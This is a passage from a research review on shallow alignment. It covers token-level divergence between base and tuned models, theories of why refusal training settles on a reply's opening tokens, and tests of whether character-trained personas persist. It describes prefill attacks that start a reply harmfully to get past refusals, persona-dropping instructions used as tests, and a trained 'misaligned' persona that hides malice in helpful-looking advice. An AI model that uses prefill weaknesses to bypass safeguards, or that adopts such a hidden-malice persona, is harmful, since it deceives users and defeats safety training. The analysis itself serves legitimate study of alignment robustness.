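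The new head recovered all of the measured safety gain. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the harm score on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, fell from 3.84 to 1.00, the same as the chat model's. Averaged over the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, the new head also recovered 58% of the chat model's gain on GSM and 78% of its gain on TruthfulQA. On TruthfulQA, the smaller model recovered 32 of the 34 points that tuning had added, while the larger one recovered 32 of 48.

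Chen and colleagues then plotted KL divergence from the chat model by position, over 100 test examples. The base model differed most over roughly the first ten tokens, where the new head removed nearly all of the difference, but the head was less successful at later positions. Tuning therefore makes large, simple changes at the start of a reply, and smaller changes later that are harder to reproduce by adjusting word choice alone.

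The shallow account of refusals would predict a change that is both early and simple. Traits are a less clear case because the new head acts at every position, so it could make kind words slightly more likely throughout a reply. That change would be superficial by this definition even though it affects tokens deep into the reply. Chen and colleagues tested maths, toxicity, safety and factual accuracy, but did not score tone.

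One of their examples follows the shifts through a whole reply to a question about the total cost of a bakery order. At fifteen places in the reply, the chat model's preferred token differed from the base model's. The first was "To", where the base model would have begun with a heading, and the last few were in the closing sentence. Most of them helped set out the solution in steps. One was a digit, a 6 where the base model preferred an 8, and it made the total correct, at $694. The base model with the new head also worked in steps and got all three subtotals right, but it added them up to $894.

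### Preferences that show in the first half of a reply

The studies above compare finished models, whereas Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) looked at the training data in *Shallow Preference Signals*. (The first author is not the Qi who led the refusal study.) They took the pairs of better and worse replies used in preference optimisation and cut off the end of both replies in each pair. They then used the shortened replies to train reward models, which score replies, and to train assistants with DPO.

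With one widely used dataset, the reward model was right on 75.9% of test pairs after training on either full replies or the first half of each reply, and on 76.4% after training on the first 40%. With only the first quarter, accuracy dropped to 69.9%. DPO gave similar results. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a win rate of 21.5% against a reference model before DPO, 24.9% after DPO on full replies and 25.2% after DPO on the first halves. After DPO on the first quarters, its win rate was 21.1%, no better than before.

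"Early" therefore covers much more text here than in the refusal studies. Half a reply is often more than a hundred tokens, and DPO did not improve the model at all when it used only a quarter of each reply. The result also holds on a dataset of human answers, where accuracy was 70.1% with full replies, 70.6% with half and 67.1% with a quarter, so the pattern is not just a by-product of how language models write.

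Qi, Qiu and colleagues also measured KL divergence between a DPO-trained model and the supervised model it started from, at each position of generated replies. The divergence was high for the early tokens and then fell. This comparison isolates the preference stage, whereas most others cover all of alignment tuning at once.

They take their results as a warning that current methods align mainly the opening of a reply, but the truncation experiments do not really establish that. Quality tends to be consistent within a reply, so a reader can usually tell from the first half which of two answers is better. The same is surely true of warmth, and being able to judge a reply's warmth from its first half does not mean that the second half is cold.

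Results also varied by category. In the dataset where half-replies matched full ones overall, accuracy on easy chat comparisons fell from 80.7% to 73.2%, but a rise on reasoning questions, from 70.4% to 77.7%, offset the drop. On another dataset, the chat score rose slightly when the replies were cut in half. In a separate test with one reward model for each criterion, cutting replies to their first tenth lowered the honesty score least, from 87% to 76%. Helpfulness fell from 89% to 73% and truthfulness from 85% to 64%.

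### Reasoning training changes scattered decisions

Models trained to reason at length give the clearest cases of changes that recur after the opening. Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answer and rewards it if it is correct. They compared a 32-billion-parameter base model with versions trained by two such methods, DAPO and SimpleRL, on solutions that the trained versions wrote to competition maths problems. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two:

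$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \parallel M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \parallel M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

Unlike KL, Jensen-Shannon divergence gives the same value whichever model comes first, and it cannot exceed $\ln 2$, about 0.69 nats. The upper bound keeps a few extreme positions from dominating an average.

The divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions with DAPO and more than 98% with SimpleRL. Averaged over many solutions, it was highest near the start, lower in the middle and slightly higher again at the end. But within single solutions, the large divergences were scattered throughout. Someone who saw only the average curve would probably conclude, wrongly for most solutions, that the training affected only the first few tokens.

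The team then tested whether the scattered changes matter. They let the base model write a solution but took the next token from the trained model wherever the two diverged strongly, up to a fixed number of times. For SimpleRL, about 38 such tokens per solution, or 3.9% of the text, raised accuracy on one year's problems from 8% to over 25%, roughly the trained model's own level. In the opposite experiment, putting 29 base-model tokens into the trained model's solutions lowered its accuracy to the base model's level. DAPO, which had improved the model much more, needed 280 tokens to raise the base model to the trained model's accuracy and 173 to reverse the gain. Accuracy changed gradually with the number of swapped tokens, and the first few swaps had a measurable effect but accounted for only part of the difference.

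These results also complicate the idea that tuning changes only a few kinds of token. Function words and reasoning terms were common at the high-divergence positions, but the word itself did not predict divergence well. "The" was among the most frequent words at those positions, yet the two models hardly differed at the great majority of its occurrences. Divergence depended on the decision the word was part of. The same may be true of kind words, with "sorry" mattering a great deal after bad news and very little inside a quotation.

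Supervised training on the same base model substantially changed many more positions. Its divergence was also highest near the start, but it was raised across the whole response. Fine-tuning therefore does not always produce the sparse pattern. How far into a reply the changes reach depends partly on the training method, which matters for character training because developers can choose the method.

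Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, found that a reasoning model differs most from models without reasoning training at the start of each sentence. They took text from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model and checked how often smaller models would have chosen a different token at each position. Between an ordinary instruction-tuned model and its base model, disagreement fell over the reply and then stayed low, as Lin and colleagues had found. Between the reasoning model and models without reasoning training, disagreement fell to about 0.2 and then rose to around 0.3. Within each sentence, it was about 0.4 for the first few tokens and quickly dropped to about 0.15. The words responsible were mostly "wait", "perhaps", "maybe", "let" and "alternatively".

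The models in this comparison differ in size as well as training, and the size difference alone could produce disagreement. But a small reasoning model from the same family agreed closely with the large one from the beginning, so size is probably not the main cause.

This is a clear example of a stylistic change that continues past the opening. Pausing to reconsider is a matter of style, and it appears as a few stock words that recur at the starts of sentences for as long as the model keeps thinking. Li and colleagues went on to have the large model write only the first few tokens of sentences and a small model write the rest. On four sets of difficult questions, this kept 86% to 100% of the large model's performance. Curiosity could plausibly appear in a similar way, as a question or a "what if" at the start of a sentence.

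### Making the hypothesis precise

The superficial alignment hypothesis is hard to confirm or refute because Zhou and colleagues did not define "knowledge", "capabilities" or "formats". Supporters have cited three different findings as evidence for it: a few examples are enough to tune a model, changing a few parameters is enough, and a good prompt is enough. Critics have replied that performance on many tasks keeps rising with more training, and concluded that the hypothesis is incomplete.

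Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, offer a definition that covers all three findings. They measure how much information someone would have to add to a model to make it good at a task. Formally, the complexity of a task $T$ at performance level $\delta$, given a model with weights $\theta$, is the length of the shortest program that uses the model and reaches that level:

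$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

The program may contain a compressed prompt, some training examples or a set of weight changes. The hypothesis is then that many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one when a pretrained model is available.

The base models tested by Vergara-Browne and colleagues, which had 3 to 32 billion parameters, scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on grade-school maths problems without help. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, brought the largest to 72.2%. Gaining the last few points takes a much longer program. The 7-billion-parameter base model needed about 5 million bits to reach its best score, whereas anything beyond 10,000 bits made little difference to the tuned version. On this account, tuning greatly reduces the number of bits needed to reach abilities that the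 base model already had. Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out that part of the effect may arise because the tuned models had already trained on data for the same task.

The new definition addresses the critics' objection by specifying a performance level, so a task can be superficial at 70% accuracy but not at 95%. It also gives reason to doubt Chen and colleagues' method, because training only the output head on the same maths problems gave neither short programs nor high accuracy. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also see no reason to restrict "superficial" to what an output head can read.

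Nobody can compute the true shortest program, so every figure is an upper limit on its length. They also found no principled cut-off for how short a program must be to count as superficial, so they report the whole trade-off between length and performance.

By this definition, warmth could be a very simple change. The instruction "Reply warmly and with interest in the person asking" is about 50 characters, or 400 bits before compression. If it makes a model warm enough to satisfy a grader, warmth is superficial by this measure, even if the model writes warmly in every sentence. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested maths, translation and instruction following, not character. To apply the measure to warmth, researchers would need a score they trusted for the warmth of a whole reply, and the result would still not show which sentences made the reply warm.

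## Why does refusal training settle on the first tokens, and does the reason hold for a trait?

Base and tuned models differ most at the start of a reply, on both harmful requests and ordinary questions. *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) argues that the first few words largely determine whether a reply is harmful, so training gains little by changing later ones. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) argues that once a refusal has begun, the base model can already predict the rest, so it learns very little from the later words of a training example.

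Neither reason necessarily applies to a trait such as warmth. Whether they do depends on persistence, which is how strongly the tone of one sentence predicts the tone of the next. Both reasons would apply if a warm first sentence made the rest almost certain to be warm, but they would be much weaker if each later sentence could still be warm or not.

### Expected harm, one token at a time

Young considers training that lowers the harm of a model's replies, with a penalty for moving away from the base model. It minimises

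$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Harm}(y)] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_\theta \parallel P_{\text{base}})$$

where $\mathrm{Harm}(y)$ is a score from 0 to 1 for the finished reply $y$, $P_\theta$ is the model in training, and $\lambda$ sets how hard the training presses against harm. The analysis follows the expected harm of a reply while the model is still writing it. After $t$ tokens, this is

$$h_t = \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Harm}(y) \mid y_1, \dots, y_t]$$

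the average harm over all the ways the model might finish from there. Each token moves the expectation by $\Delta_t = h_t - h_{t-1}$. These moves average zero, because the expectation before a token already takes every possible next token into account.

Suppose a partly trained model answers a harmful request with "Sure" 20% of the time and otherwise begins "I cannot". Replies that begin with "Sure" are harmful 90% of the time, and the others 2% of the time. Before the first word, the expected harm is 0.196. "Sure" raises it by 0.704, and "I" lowers it by 0.176.

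Young calls the average squared move at a position its harm information, $I_t = \mathbb{E}[\Delta_t^2]$, and proves that the information at all positions adds up to the total variance of harm. In the example, the first word's information is about 0.124. If every reply scores either 0 or 1, the total variance is 0.196 × 0.804, or about 0.158, so the first word accounts for 79% of it.

### Why the gradient vanishes once harm is settled

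Training changes a model by following a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights alters the objective fastest. Young shows that position $t$ contributes this much to the gradient of expected harm:

$$G_t = \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\!\left[\mathrm{Cov}\big(h_t,\ \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

The second term in the covariance is the change in the weights that would make token $y_t$ more likely. The covariance is large when some candidate tokens lead to much more harm than others.

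In the proof, the harm of a reply is the average harm across replies plus a change at each token position, $\Delta_1$ to $\Delta_T$. The changes before position $t$ do not depend on the token there, and the changes after it average zero whichever token the model picks, so on average only $\Delta_t$ depends on that token.

In the example, the model chooses its first word using a raw score for each token, called a logit. Raising the logit of "Sure" increases expected harm at a rate of 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.88, or about 0.14 per unit, so training lowers that logit. Deep in a harmful answer, at a position where every candidate token leads to an expected harm of 0.9, the covariance is zero, so training does not favor any token over another.

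If harm depends only on the first $k$ tokens, the gradient is exactly zero at every later position. Young calls the smallest such $k$ the harm horizon. Without a sharp horizon there is still a limit:

$$\lVert G_t \rVert^2 \le \bar{F}\, I_t$$

$\bar{F}$ caps how sensitively the token probabilities respond to the weights. For small $\lambda$, the KL divergence at position $t$ after training is at most on the order of $\lambda^2 I_t$. If one position has a hundredth of another's information, its gradient limit is a tenth as high and its KL limit is a hundredth as high.

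Qi and colleagues describe promoting a few refusal words as a local optimum, which leaves open whether better training could find a deeper solution. Young argues that promoting those words is the best solution for the stated objective, so finding a deeper one would require a different objective rather than more data or better optimisation.

The theorems alone do not support so strong a conclusion. They establish what follows if the opening of a reply determines whether it is harmful, but the paper does not measure harm information in a real model. The KL bound also averages over replies written by the trained model, so it does not apply directly to the refusal curve. Lin and colleagues' ordinary questions hardly involved harm.

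A transformer, the kind of network behind these models, uses the same weights at every position, so training that changes the first word can shift the probabilities of the fiftieth as a side effect. Young predicts in an appendix that a safety-trained model can therefore have a KL above zero late in a harmful answer while being no more likely than its base model to break off and refuse. Late KL would then not be evidence of recovery. For a trait, this side effect could be useful, because weights that make a kind word more likely in the first sentence may also make it more likely in the tenth.

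### Later words that the base model already predicts

Lyu and colleagues start from autoregressive consistency, their term for a model's tendency to continue a text the way it began. The strict form requires the base model to give the actual next token of a training reply a probability above $1 - \epsilon$ at every position after some point $t_c$, however small $\epsilon$ is.

Supervised training raises the probability of each token in an example reply. The push on a token's logit is one minus its current probability, so a token with a probability of 0.01 gets a push of 0.99, while one with a probability of 0.99 gets a push of only 0.01. If the base model already gives probabilities near 1 to the tokens that follow "I cannot help with", training on the rest of the refusal changes the model very little.

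Lyu and colleagues bound how far a small change in the weights can move the probabilities at late positions. The bound is proportional to $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, which is about 0.14 when $\epsilon$ is 0.01. They then extend the argument to many training steps. The first update hardly moves the late probabilities, so they stay close to 1 and the next update hardly moves them either. The argument covers both supervised training and DPO, but it requires the learning rate to shrink as the number of steps grows, so it applies only to a limited total amount of training.

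Lyu and colleagues checked their assumption on the examples from Qi and colleagues' recovery training. In the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the actual next token rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off at around 0.5, far from certainty, for both refusals and harmful answers. Lyu and colleagues accept that this supports only a "soft" version of their assumption, but point out that 0.5 is already high for open-ended text, where many wordings would fit.

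The gap matters more than they suggest, because when $\epsilon$ is 0.5, $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$ equals 1, and the quantity it bounds is below 1 for any set of probabilities. At the measured probabilities, the proof therefore does not show that the model learns less from late tokens. The informal argument still holds, since training pushes a token with a probability of 0.5 about half as hard as one with a probability near 0. The average of 0.5 may also come from a mixture of near-certain tokens and a few surprising ones, in which case training would concentrate on the surprising ones wherever they fall. The reasoning models that Alibaba's team studied changed in much this way, at scattered decisions throughout a solution.

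A warm reply probably has more of these surprising tokens than a refusal. The base model can easily predict "that" after "I'm so sorry to hear", but it is much less able to predict that the third paragraph will ask how the person has been sleeping. If example replies keep including content that the base model would not have produced, the model can still learn from their later tokens.

### Is shallowness built into next-token training?

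If refusal training settled on the first tokens because of how language models train in general, the same cause would apply to every trait, however persistent. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues make roughly this argument in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*. They attribute shallow alignment to the loss that supervised training, RLHF and DPO share, which sums one term per token. The preprint, *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, calls the pattern an inevitable result of this kind of training.

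Bach and colleagues propose two mechanisms. Early tokens have shorter chains of dependency behind them, so they supposedly receive stronger gradients. Early tokens also serve as context for every later prediction, so parameters that affect them receive gradients from many terms of the loss, while a late token contributes only to its own term.

Both mechanisms are doubtful as explanations of early KL. A transformer passes every token through the same number of layers and can attend directly to any earlier token. In supervised training the earlier tokens come from the example text, so the gradient from the loss at token 300 does not have to pass back through 299 steps of generation. The model's internal state at an early token does influence many later predictions, but this favors training the model to store useful information at that token, which is different from changing the words it writes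 there.

Bach and colleagues define a measure of gradient strength at each position, but their evidence is mainly KL curves and counts of tokens that the base model favours. In one test on harmful prompts with a Llama 3.1 model, KL fell from about 1.8 at the first token to about 0.5 near the twentieth. Prefills of four tokens succeeded 47.5% of the time. The late KL of 0.5 and the weak recovery together match what Young's account of shared weights predicts, but a proper test would also need the base model's recovery rate.

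Results from other kinds of training also suggest that changes need not concentrate in the first tokens. In the Alibaba study, supervised training on reasoning changed the model across whole responses, and Li and colleagues found a reasoning model diverging at the start of sentence after sentence. These models also learned by predicting one token at a time, so the early concentration seems to depend on what the training rewards and what its examples contain.

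### A warm reply in ten sentences

Young's method can use a score for a trait instead of harm, and the same steps then show where training can act on that trait in a reply. Trait information is the share of the variation in that score that a given position determines.

Suppose a reply has ten sentences, each warm with probability one half. The reply's score is the share of its sentences that are warm. Let $r$ be the persistence, here the correlation between neighbouring sentences, and assume that a sentence's tone depends on earlier sentences only through the one just before it. Each sentence after the first then has the same tone as the one before it with probability $(1 + r)/2$.

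If the first sentence turns out warm, the expected score rises from 0.5 to 0.55 when $r$ is 0, because only one sentence of the ten has changed. When $r$ is 0.9, the expected score rises to 0.83, since the following sentences will probably be warm too. The effect on the next sentence is $r$ times as large, on the one after that $r^2$ times as large, and so on. Over $n$ sentences the effects add up to

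$$S(n) = 1 + r + \dots + r^{n-1} = \frac{1 - r^n}{1 - r}$$

The variance of a single sentence is 0.25, so the amounts of information are

$$I_1 = 0.25\left(\frac{S(10)}{10}\right)^2, \qquad I_t = 0.25\,(1 - r^2)\left(\frac{S(11 - t)}{10}\right)^2 \quad \text{for } t \ge 2$$

The factor $1 - r^2$ appears from the second sentence on because part of the answer is already known from the sentence before. Dividing each amount by the total gives the shares below.

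| Persistence $r$ | Chance of matching the sentence before | First sentence | Second sentence | Tenth sentence | First five together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 15% | 11% | 3% | 61% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 58% | 10% | 0.3% | 89% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Refusals sit near the bottom of this table because a base model that has written that it cannot help almost never goes on to help. For warmth, the answer changes completely between the first row and the last, and the theory doesn't determine which row is right. Even at $r = 0.9$, the first sentence may be twenty tokens long, so the concentration is much looser than in a refusal, where it covers only a few tokens.

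Persistence changes the total amount of information as well as each sentence's share of it, and the limit on KL depends on the amount. At $r = 0.9$ the fifth sentence has only 6% of the total, compared with 10% when sentences are independent. But the total is about seven times as large, because whole replies now lean warm or cold, so the fifth sentence has about four times as much information. A fairly persistent trait could therefore have a KL curve that falls steeply and still leave the middle of the reply more room to change than a trait that varies independently from sentence to sentence.

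The model may be too simple in assuming that each sentence depends only on the one before it. A writer who has decided to be kind tends to stay kind, so the warmth of the tenth sentence may depend on the whole reply. The correlation between neighbouring sentences would then understate how much can be learned from the first few sentences together. Researchers would also need to measure persistence within replies to a single prompt, since pooling condolence letters with coding questions would make sentences look correlated because the subjects differ.

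### Evidence on how early a score is settled

None of these studies measured the persistence of warmth, but Qi, Qiu and colleagues, who cut off the ends of replies in preference data, provide some indirect evidence. They had a DPO-trained model write the first part of a reply and the supervised model it had started from write the rest. This gave a better trade-off between reward model score and total KL than blending the two models' probabilities at every token.

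The better trade-off is consistent with the quality of an opening carrying over into text that another model writes. However, a second scheme also beat blending. It used the DPO model's token wherever the KL at that position exceeded a threshold, and the supervised model's token everywhere else. That scheme can choose DPO tokens anywhere in a reply, so these experiments do not separate the effect of early tokens from that of a few important tokens scattered through the text.

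Reward models trained on shortened replies are similarly hard to interpret. They did well above chance with only the first tenth of each reply, so the opening clearly carries a good deal of the signal. But if the two replies in a pair come from different models, the opening may just reveal which model wrote each reply. Young's quantity concerns variation among replies from the same model to the same prompt, which could be much harder to judge from the first tenth.

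### The scoring rule can move the information

The ten-sentence example assumes that the score is an average over the finished reply. Other rules give very different results with the same model. Suppose the sentences are independent and a grader passes a reply only if all ten are warm. The tenth sentence then holds about half of the information, the ninth a quarter, and the first about 0.1%. Most replies have failed long before the end, and for the few that have not, everything depends on the last sentence. (Only about one reply in a thousand passes, so the total information is about a twenty-fifth of what it was with the average.)

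If a grader judged a reply by its first sentence and ignored the rest, all of the information about the score would be in that sentence, even though the sentences are still independent. Young notes that a reward model, which in practice stands in for the true score, may have a horizon of its own. A developer could easily create one by accident by scoring only the first half of each reply to save computing time, since reward models do about as well with half. Training could then put no direct pressure on the second half, however much the warmth there varied.

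### Information permits a change but does not guarantee one

Young's result on KL is an upper limit that holds only for small $\lambda$. In the ten-sentence example, with $r = 1$ and $\lambda = 10$, the approximation behind the limit gives 12.5 nats for the first sentence, but a choice between warm and not warm at even odds can contribute at most $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats.

When training is strong, the pattern of KL across sentences holds better than its size. If training makes every sentence warm, the KL from choosing the tone is 0.69 nats for the first sentence and $-\ln((1 + r)/2)$ for each later one. At $r = 0.9$, each later sentence contributes 0.05 nats, so the first sentence has 60% of the total, close to the 58% in the table. At $r = 0.5$, it has 21%, compared with 15% in the table. In this example, the first sentence's share still depends on persistence under strong training.

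A more serious difficulty is that training may not use information about a trait even when it is spread evenly through a reply. The gradient at a position is an average over everything the model might have written before, and Young points out that the limit can be loose when different preceding texts call for changes in different directions. This may well happen with warmth, since the kind choice may be to say less after someone mentions a death and more after they first succeed at baking bread. Some of these changes could cancel out late in a reply, where the preceding texts vary most. Cancellation is less likely in a refusal, where the same few words are right nearly every time.

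### Replies the model never writes

All of these averages are over replies the model writes itself during training. If it already opens warmly 99% of the time, only one training reply in a hundred continues from a cold opening. If a user prefills the reply with an insult the model would never write, training may have put no pressure on what comes next. Training could still change the whole of an ordinary reply if trait information were spread evenly through it, but that would not teach the model to recover from the insult.

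Small lapses do occur in training replies. When sentences are independent, nearly every ten-sentence reply contains at least one change of tone, so the training data often includes a flat sentence followed by more text. At $r = 0.9$, only about 37% of replies contain a change. High persistence therefore concentrates the information early in the reply and makes examples of recovery rarer. A model trained this way might recover from a slightly brisk opening, which resembles its own lapses, but still continue in the tone of an openly hostile one.

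Young's analysis also treats each prompt and each turn separately. The information profile may differ between a request for comfort and a request for code, and a tone set in one turn may persist into the next. The paper has no rule for combining these cases.

### Supervised and preference training differ here

The zero-gradient theorem applies most directly to reinforcement learning on a score for the model's own replies. Supervised training instead compares the model's prediction with the example text at every token, so the gradient disappears only where the two already agree. Suppose the example replies end with a line of encouragement 90% of the time, and the base model, given the same nine sentences before it, would write one 30% of the time. The average push toward adding that line is 0.6, the difference between the two rates, even if the first nine sentences already make the reply's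 warmth clear to any grader.

In supervised training, then, how predictable the text is matters more than how much it reveals about the trait. If a warm opening makes the base model continue as the examples do, there is little left to learn, so the change will be shallow. If the examples contain habits that the base model would not supply, such as returning at the end to something the user mentioned in passing, the change can reach the last line. Supervised examples can also include text that the model would never write itself, which is how Qi and colleagues taught recovery from harmful openings.

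DPO lies between these cases, and the source of the pairs matters. If a developer samples both replies from the model and labels them only by their score, then once the score is settled, the next token has the same distribution in the better replies as in the worse ones. Its expected gradient at the first step is therefore zero, as in Young's theorem. This argument fails if the replies come from a human writer or another model, because the texts can differ systematically to the end. Lyu and colleagues show that at the start of DPO, every token of the better reply has the same weight in the gradient, and every token of the worse reply has the opposite weight. Each token's effect on the model then depends on how predictable it was. This is one possible reason standard DPO, trained on stored pairs, had effects well past the opening in Kumar and colleagues' study.

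A developer can also build in shallowness deliberately. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) modifies DPO to give earlier tokens more weight, with a parameter $\gamma$ setting how quickly the weight decays, and reports better results than standard DPO on a range of benchmarks. If the weight fell by 2% with each token, the hundredth token would count for about 13% as much as the first. That may be sensible when the benchmark rewards overall quality. For a trait with low persistence, it would reduce the training pressure on later sentences that still carried much of the information about the trait. The result would look like evidence that character is shallow, even though the developer's weighting had caused the shallowness.

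## Do character-trained models stay in character when pushed out of it?

A model with ordinary refusal training tends to continue a harmful answer once someone has started it. In the nearest published tests for character, Maiya and colleagues tried to push trained personas out of character in two ways, and the personas mostly stayed in character. The same models did much worse when they had to write an email in the middle of a larger task, although nothing in the task pushed against the persona. All of these tests score whole texts, so they provide little direct evidence about token depth.

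### Training a persona into a small model

Maiya and colleagues took three small assistant models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) and trained a separate version of each for each of eleven personas. Several personas are styles a reader would notice within a sentence, such as sarcastic, poetic, mathematical and over-apologetic. Others are closer to values. The loving persona is gentle and validates people's feelings, the flourishing persona tells hard truths for the good of humanity, and the misaligned persona hides malice in advice that looks helpful.

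Each persona starts as a constitution, a handwritten list of about ten first-person statements. The humorous persona's constitution includes "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter".

In the distillation stage, a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answers a set of prompts in character with the constitution in its system prompt. The small model answers the same prompts without it. DPO then trains the small model to favour the larger model's answers over its own. The training examples do not include the constitution, so the small model has to learn to show the persona without being told to.

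This recipe gives some reason to expect changes late in a reply, because the better reply in each pair comes from a different model, and its wording can differ all the way to the end. Maiya and colleagues also added a small supervised term on the teacher's replies and a penalty on the KL divergence at every token, which discourages a large shift at any single position. They did not report KL by position.

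In the second stage, introspection, the distilled model writes about itself. It answers each of ten prompts a thousand times. The prompts include requests for a letter to an older version of itself and a Wikipedia-style biography. It also generates 2,000 ten-turn conversations with itself. Supervised training on these 12,000 transcripts produces the finished model.

One example suggests that the second stage, introspection, can make a trait appear where a stock opening would not help. Asked for a haiku, the original Llama wrote about snow and moonlight, and the version trained to be humorous wrote about snowflakes and winter after distillation. After introspection, it compared its thoughts to popcorn. A haiku has no room for a joking preamble, so the humour had to be in the poem. Maiya and colleagues call the observation anecdotal.

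### Telling the model to drop the role

Maiya and colleagues tested "depth of character" by telling models to stop playing a role, then using a classifier to check for the persona. They used 500 prompts from outside the training data and added one of eight instructions to each, such as "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY. Respond naturally only." For comparison, they ran the same test on models given the persona by a system prompt or by steering.

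Steering held up much better than a system prompt on Llama and Gemma but did poorly on Qwen. The trained models scored highest on average, and distillation with introspection did better than distillation alone. In his 2026 lecture, Lambert, a co-author, calls the result intuitive but says nobody had shown it before.

The score is an average over eight instructions that ask for different things. One tells the model to respond only in the way that feels most like itself, and a model that is sarcastic by default obeys it by being sarcastic. Another asks for a neutral tone, so a sarcastic reply disobeys it, yet both replies count as successes. A developer would probably want a warm model to stay warm after the first instruction, but might well want it to tone the warmth down after the second. A high score therefore reflects both a stable character and a reluctance to follow instructions about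 style.

### What the classifier's score means

The classifier is a fine-tuned ModernBERT, a small language model suited to sorting texts. For every reply, it gives the probability of each of the eleven personas. Maiya and colleagues trained one classifier for each of the three starting models, using replies written without pressure to drop the role.

They report its performance as an F1 score, which combines two rates. Precision is the share of replies labelled with a persona that really came from it, and recall is the share of that persona's replies that the classifier found:

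$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If a test contains 100 sarcastic replies and the classifier labels 80 replies sarcastic, 60 of them correctly, then precision is 0.75 (60/80), recall is 0.60 (60/100), and F1 is about 0.67. When F1 is averaged over the eleven personas, a score of 1 would mean no mistakes, and random guessing would score about 0.09.

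The score measures how easily the classifier can tell the personas apart, not how strongly a reply shows a trait, so a faint but distinctive habit could score high. The classifier also has no category for an ordinary assistant, so it has to assign a reply with no persona to one of the eleven personas.

Steered models can score high on staying in character while writing badly. Steered Llama and Gemma models stayed recognisable under pressure, but a judge model rated the fully trained models' replies more coherent in 78% and 82% of comparisons. In one example, a steered sarcastic model answered a question about vaccines with a stream of capital letters and long hyphenated strings, which a classifier would still easily recognise as sarcastic.

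The main problem for token depth is that the classifier reads the whole reply and returns one label. Maiya and colleagues print two sarcastic replies from Llama to the same question, one from each stage of training, and both begin with "Oh". A classifier could learn a lot from that word alone. The sarcasm in these two replies lasts to the final sentence, but the F1 score would be the same if it had stopped after the first sentence.

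### An earlier answer out of character

The other test, which Maiya and colleagues call a prefill attack, is closer to the refusal experiments. The original model, from before character training, answers a user's question. The user then writes "Tell me more", and a character-trained model replies with the original model's answer in its context as if it were its own. The classifier scores only the new reply.

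| F1 score on the reply to "Tell me more" | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| After distillation only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| After distillation and introspection | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

Even the distilled models stayed in character more often than not, and the finished ones nearly always did. Qwen was the hardest to change. Lambert says in his newsletter, Interconnects, that Qwen models have more rigidly defined personalities, which are harder to remove through character training.

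This is good evidence of recovery from one turn to the next, but it differs from a prefill in the refusal studies, where the unwanted text is the start of the same reply. Here the off-character answer is complete, the user speaks again, and the template inserts a new assistant header, after which the trained model generates its own first words. Zhang and colleagues found with refusals that a new header can be enough to bring back trained behaviour that a long prefill had suppressed. A model whose persona depended entirely on its opening words could therefore pass this test, as it could with the instruction to drop the role. Only a test that starts the reply itself out of character would distinguish that model from one whose persona lasts beyond its opening words.

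The off-character text is also mild because it comes from the original models, which are polite, helpful assistants. The loving persona never has to recover from a cold or hostile answer, only from an ordinary helpful one that is barely out of character. Such an answer is further out of character for the sarcastic persona, but the published scores average over all eleven personas and don't show the difference.

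It is also unclear why introspection helped. Each distillation example contains a single question and answer, whereas the introspection data include long conversations, so the second stage may have taught the models to keep up the persona after the first turn. The introspection stage also added about 8 million tokens of training data to the 6 million used for distillation. Maiya and colleagues suggest that the models' own reflections teach finer details of the character, but they did not train a comparison model on the same amount of other in-character text. The earlier turns in the self-conversations are in character, so this data gave the models little practice at returning to the character after a turn that broke it.

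### The same models writing emails

A 2026 replication tested whether the released models' personas also show when the model is working on a task. It covered ten of the eleven personas, leaving out the misaligned one because access to those models is restricted. Each model got a long system prompt with a list of tools and some background, followed by a task from the user. The model then made tool calls and received simulated results until it sent an email. The original classifiers scored the body of that email.

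The fully trained models' personas were much less recognisable in the emails than in ordinary chat. On chat prompts, Llama scored 0.94, Qwen 0.86 and Gemma 0.91, but on the emails they scored between 0.29 and 0.55. The email scores were still well above chance, and training clearly helped, since models trained only with distillation scored 0.18 to 0.26 and untrained models scored close to chance.

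The replication presents its chat scores as reproducing the 0.95, 0.86 and 0.95 in the table above, but those figures come from the "Tell me more" test, while the replication scored first replies to ordinary prompts. If the two sets of scores are comparable, an off-character earlier answer barely lowers a fully trained model's score, and being in the middle of a task lowers it by 30 points or more.

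A reader of the replication suggested that the drop might come from the email rather than the tools, since a model could keep its character out of anything it writes on a user's behalf. In a follow-up control, the models drafted the email in a chat, with the parts of the system prompt about tools removed. Most of the drop came from the task setting, and a smaller part from the email itself.

The control also makes it less likely that scores dropped only because the classifier, which was trained on chat replies, classified emails poorly. In that case, the emails drafted in chat should have scored as badly as those written during a task, but they scored better. The two kinds of email may still differ in other ways, such as length, that make a persona harder to detect. The drop also varied a good deal between personas, and all three models have fewer than 10 billion parameters.

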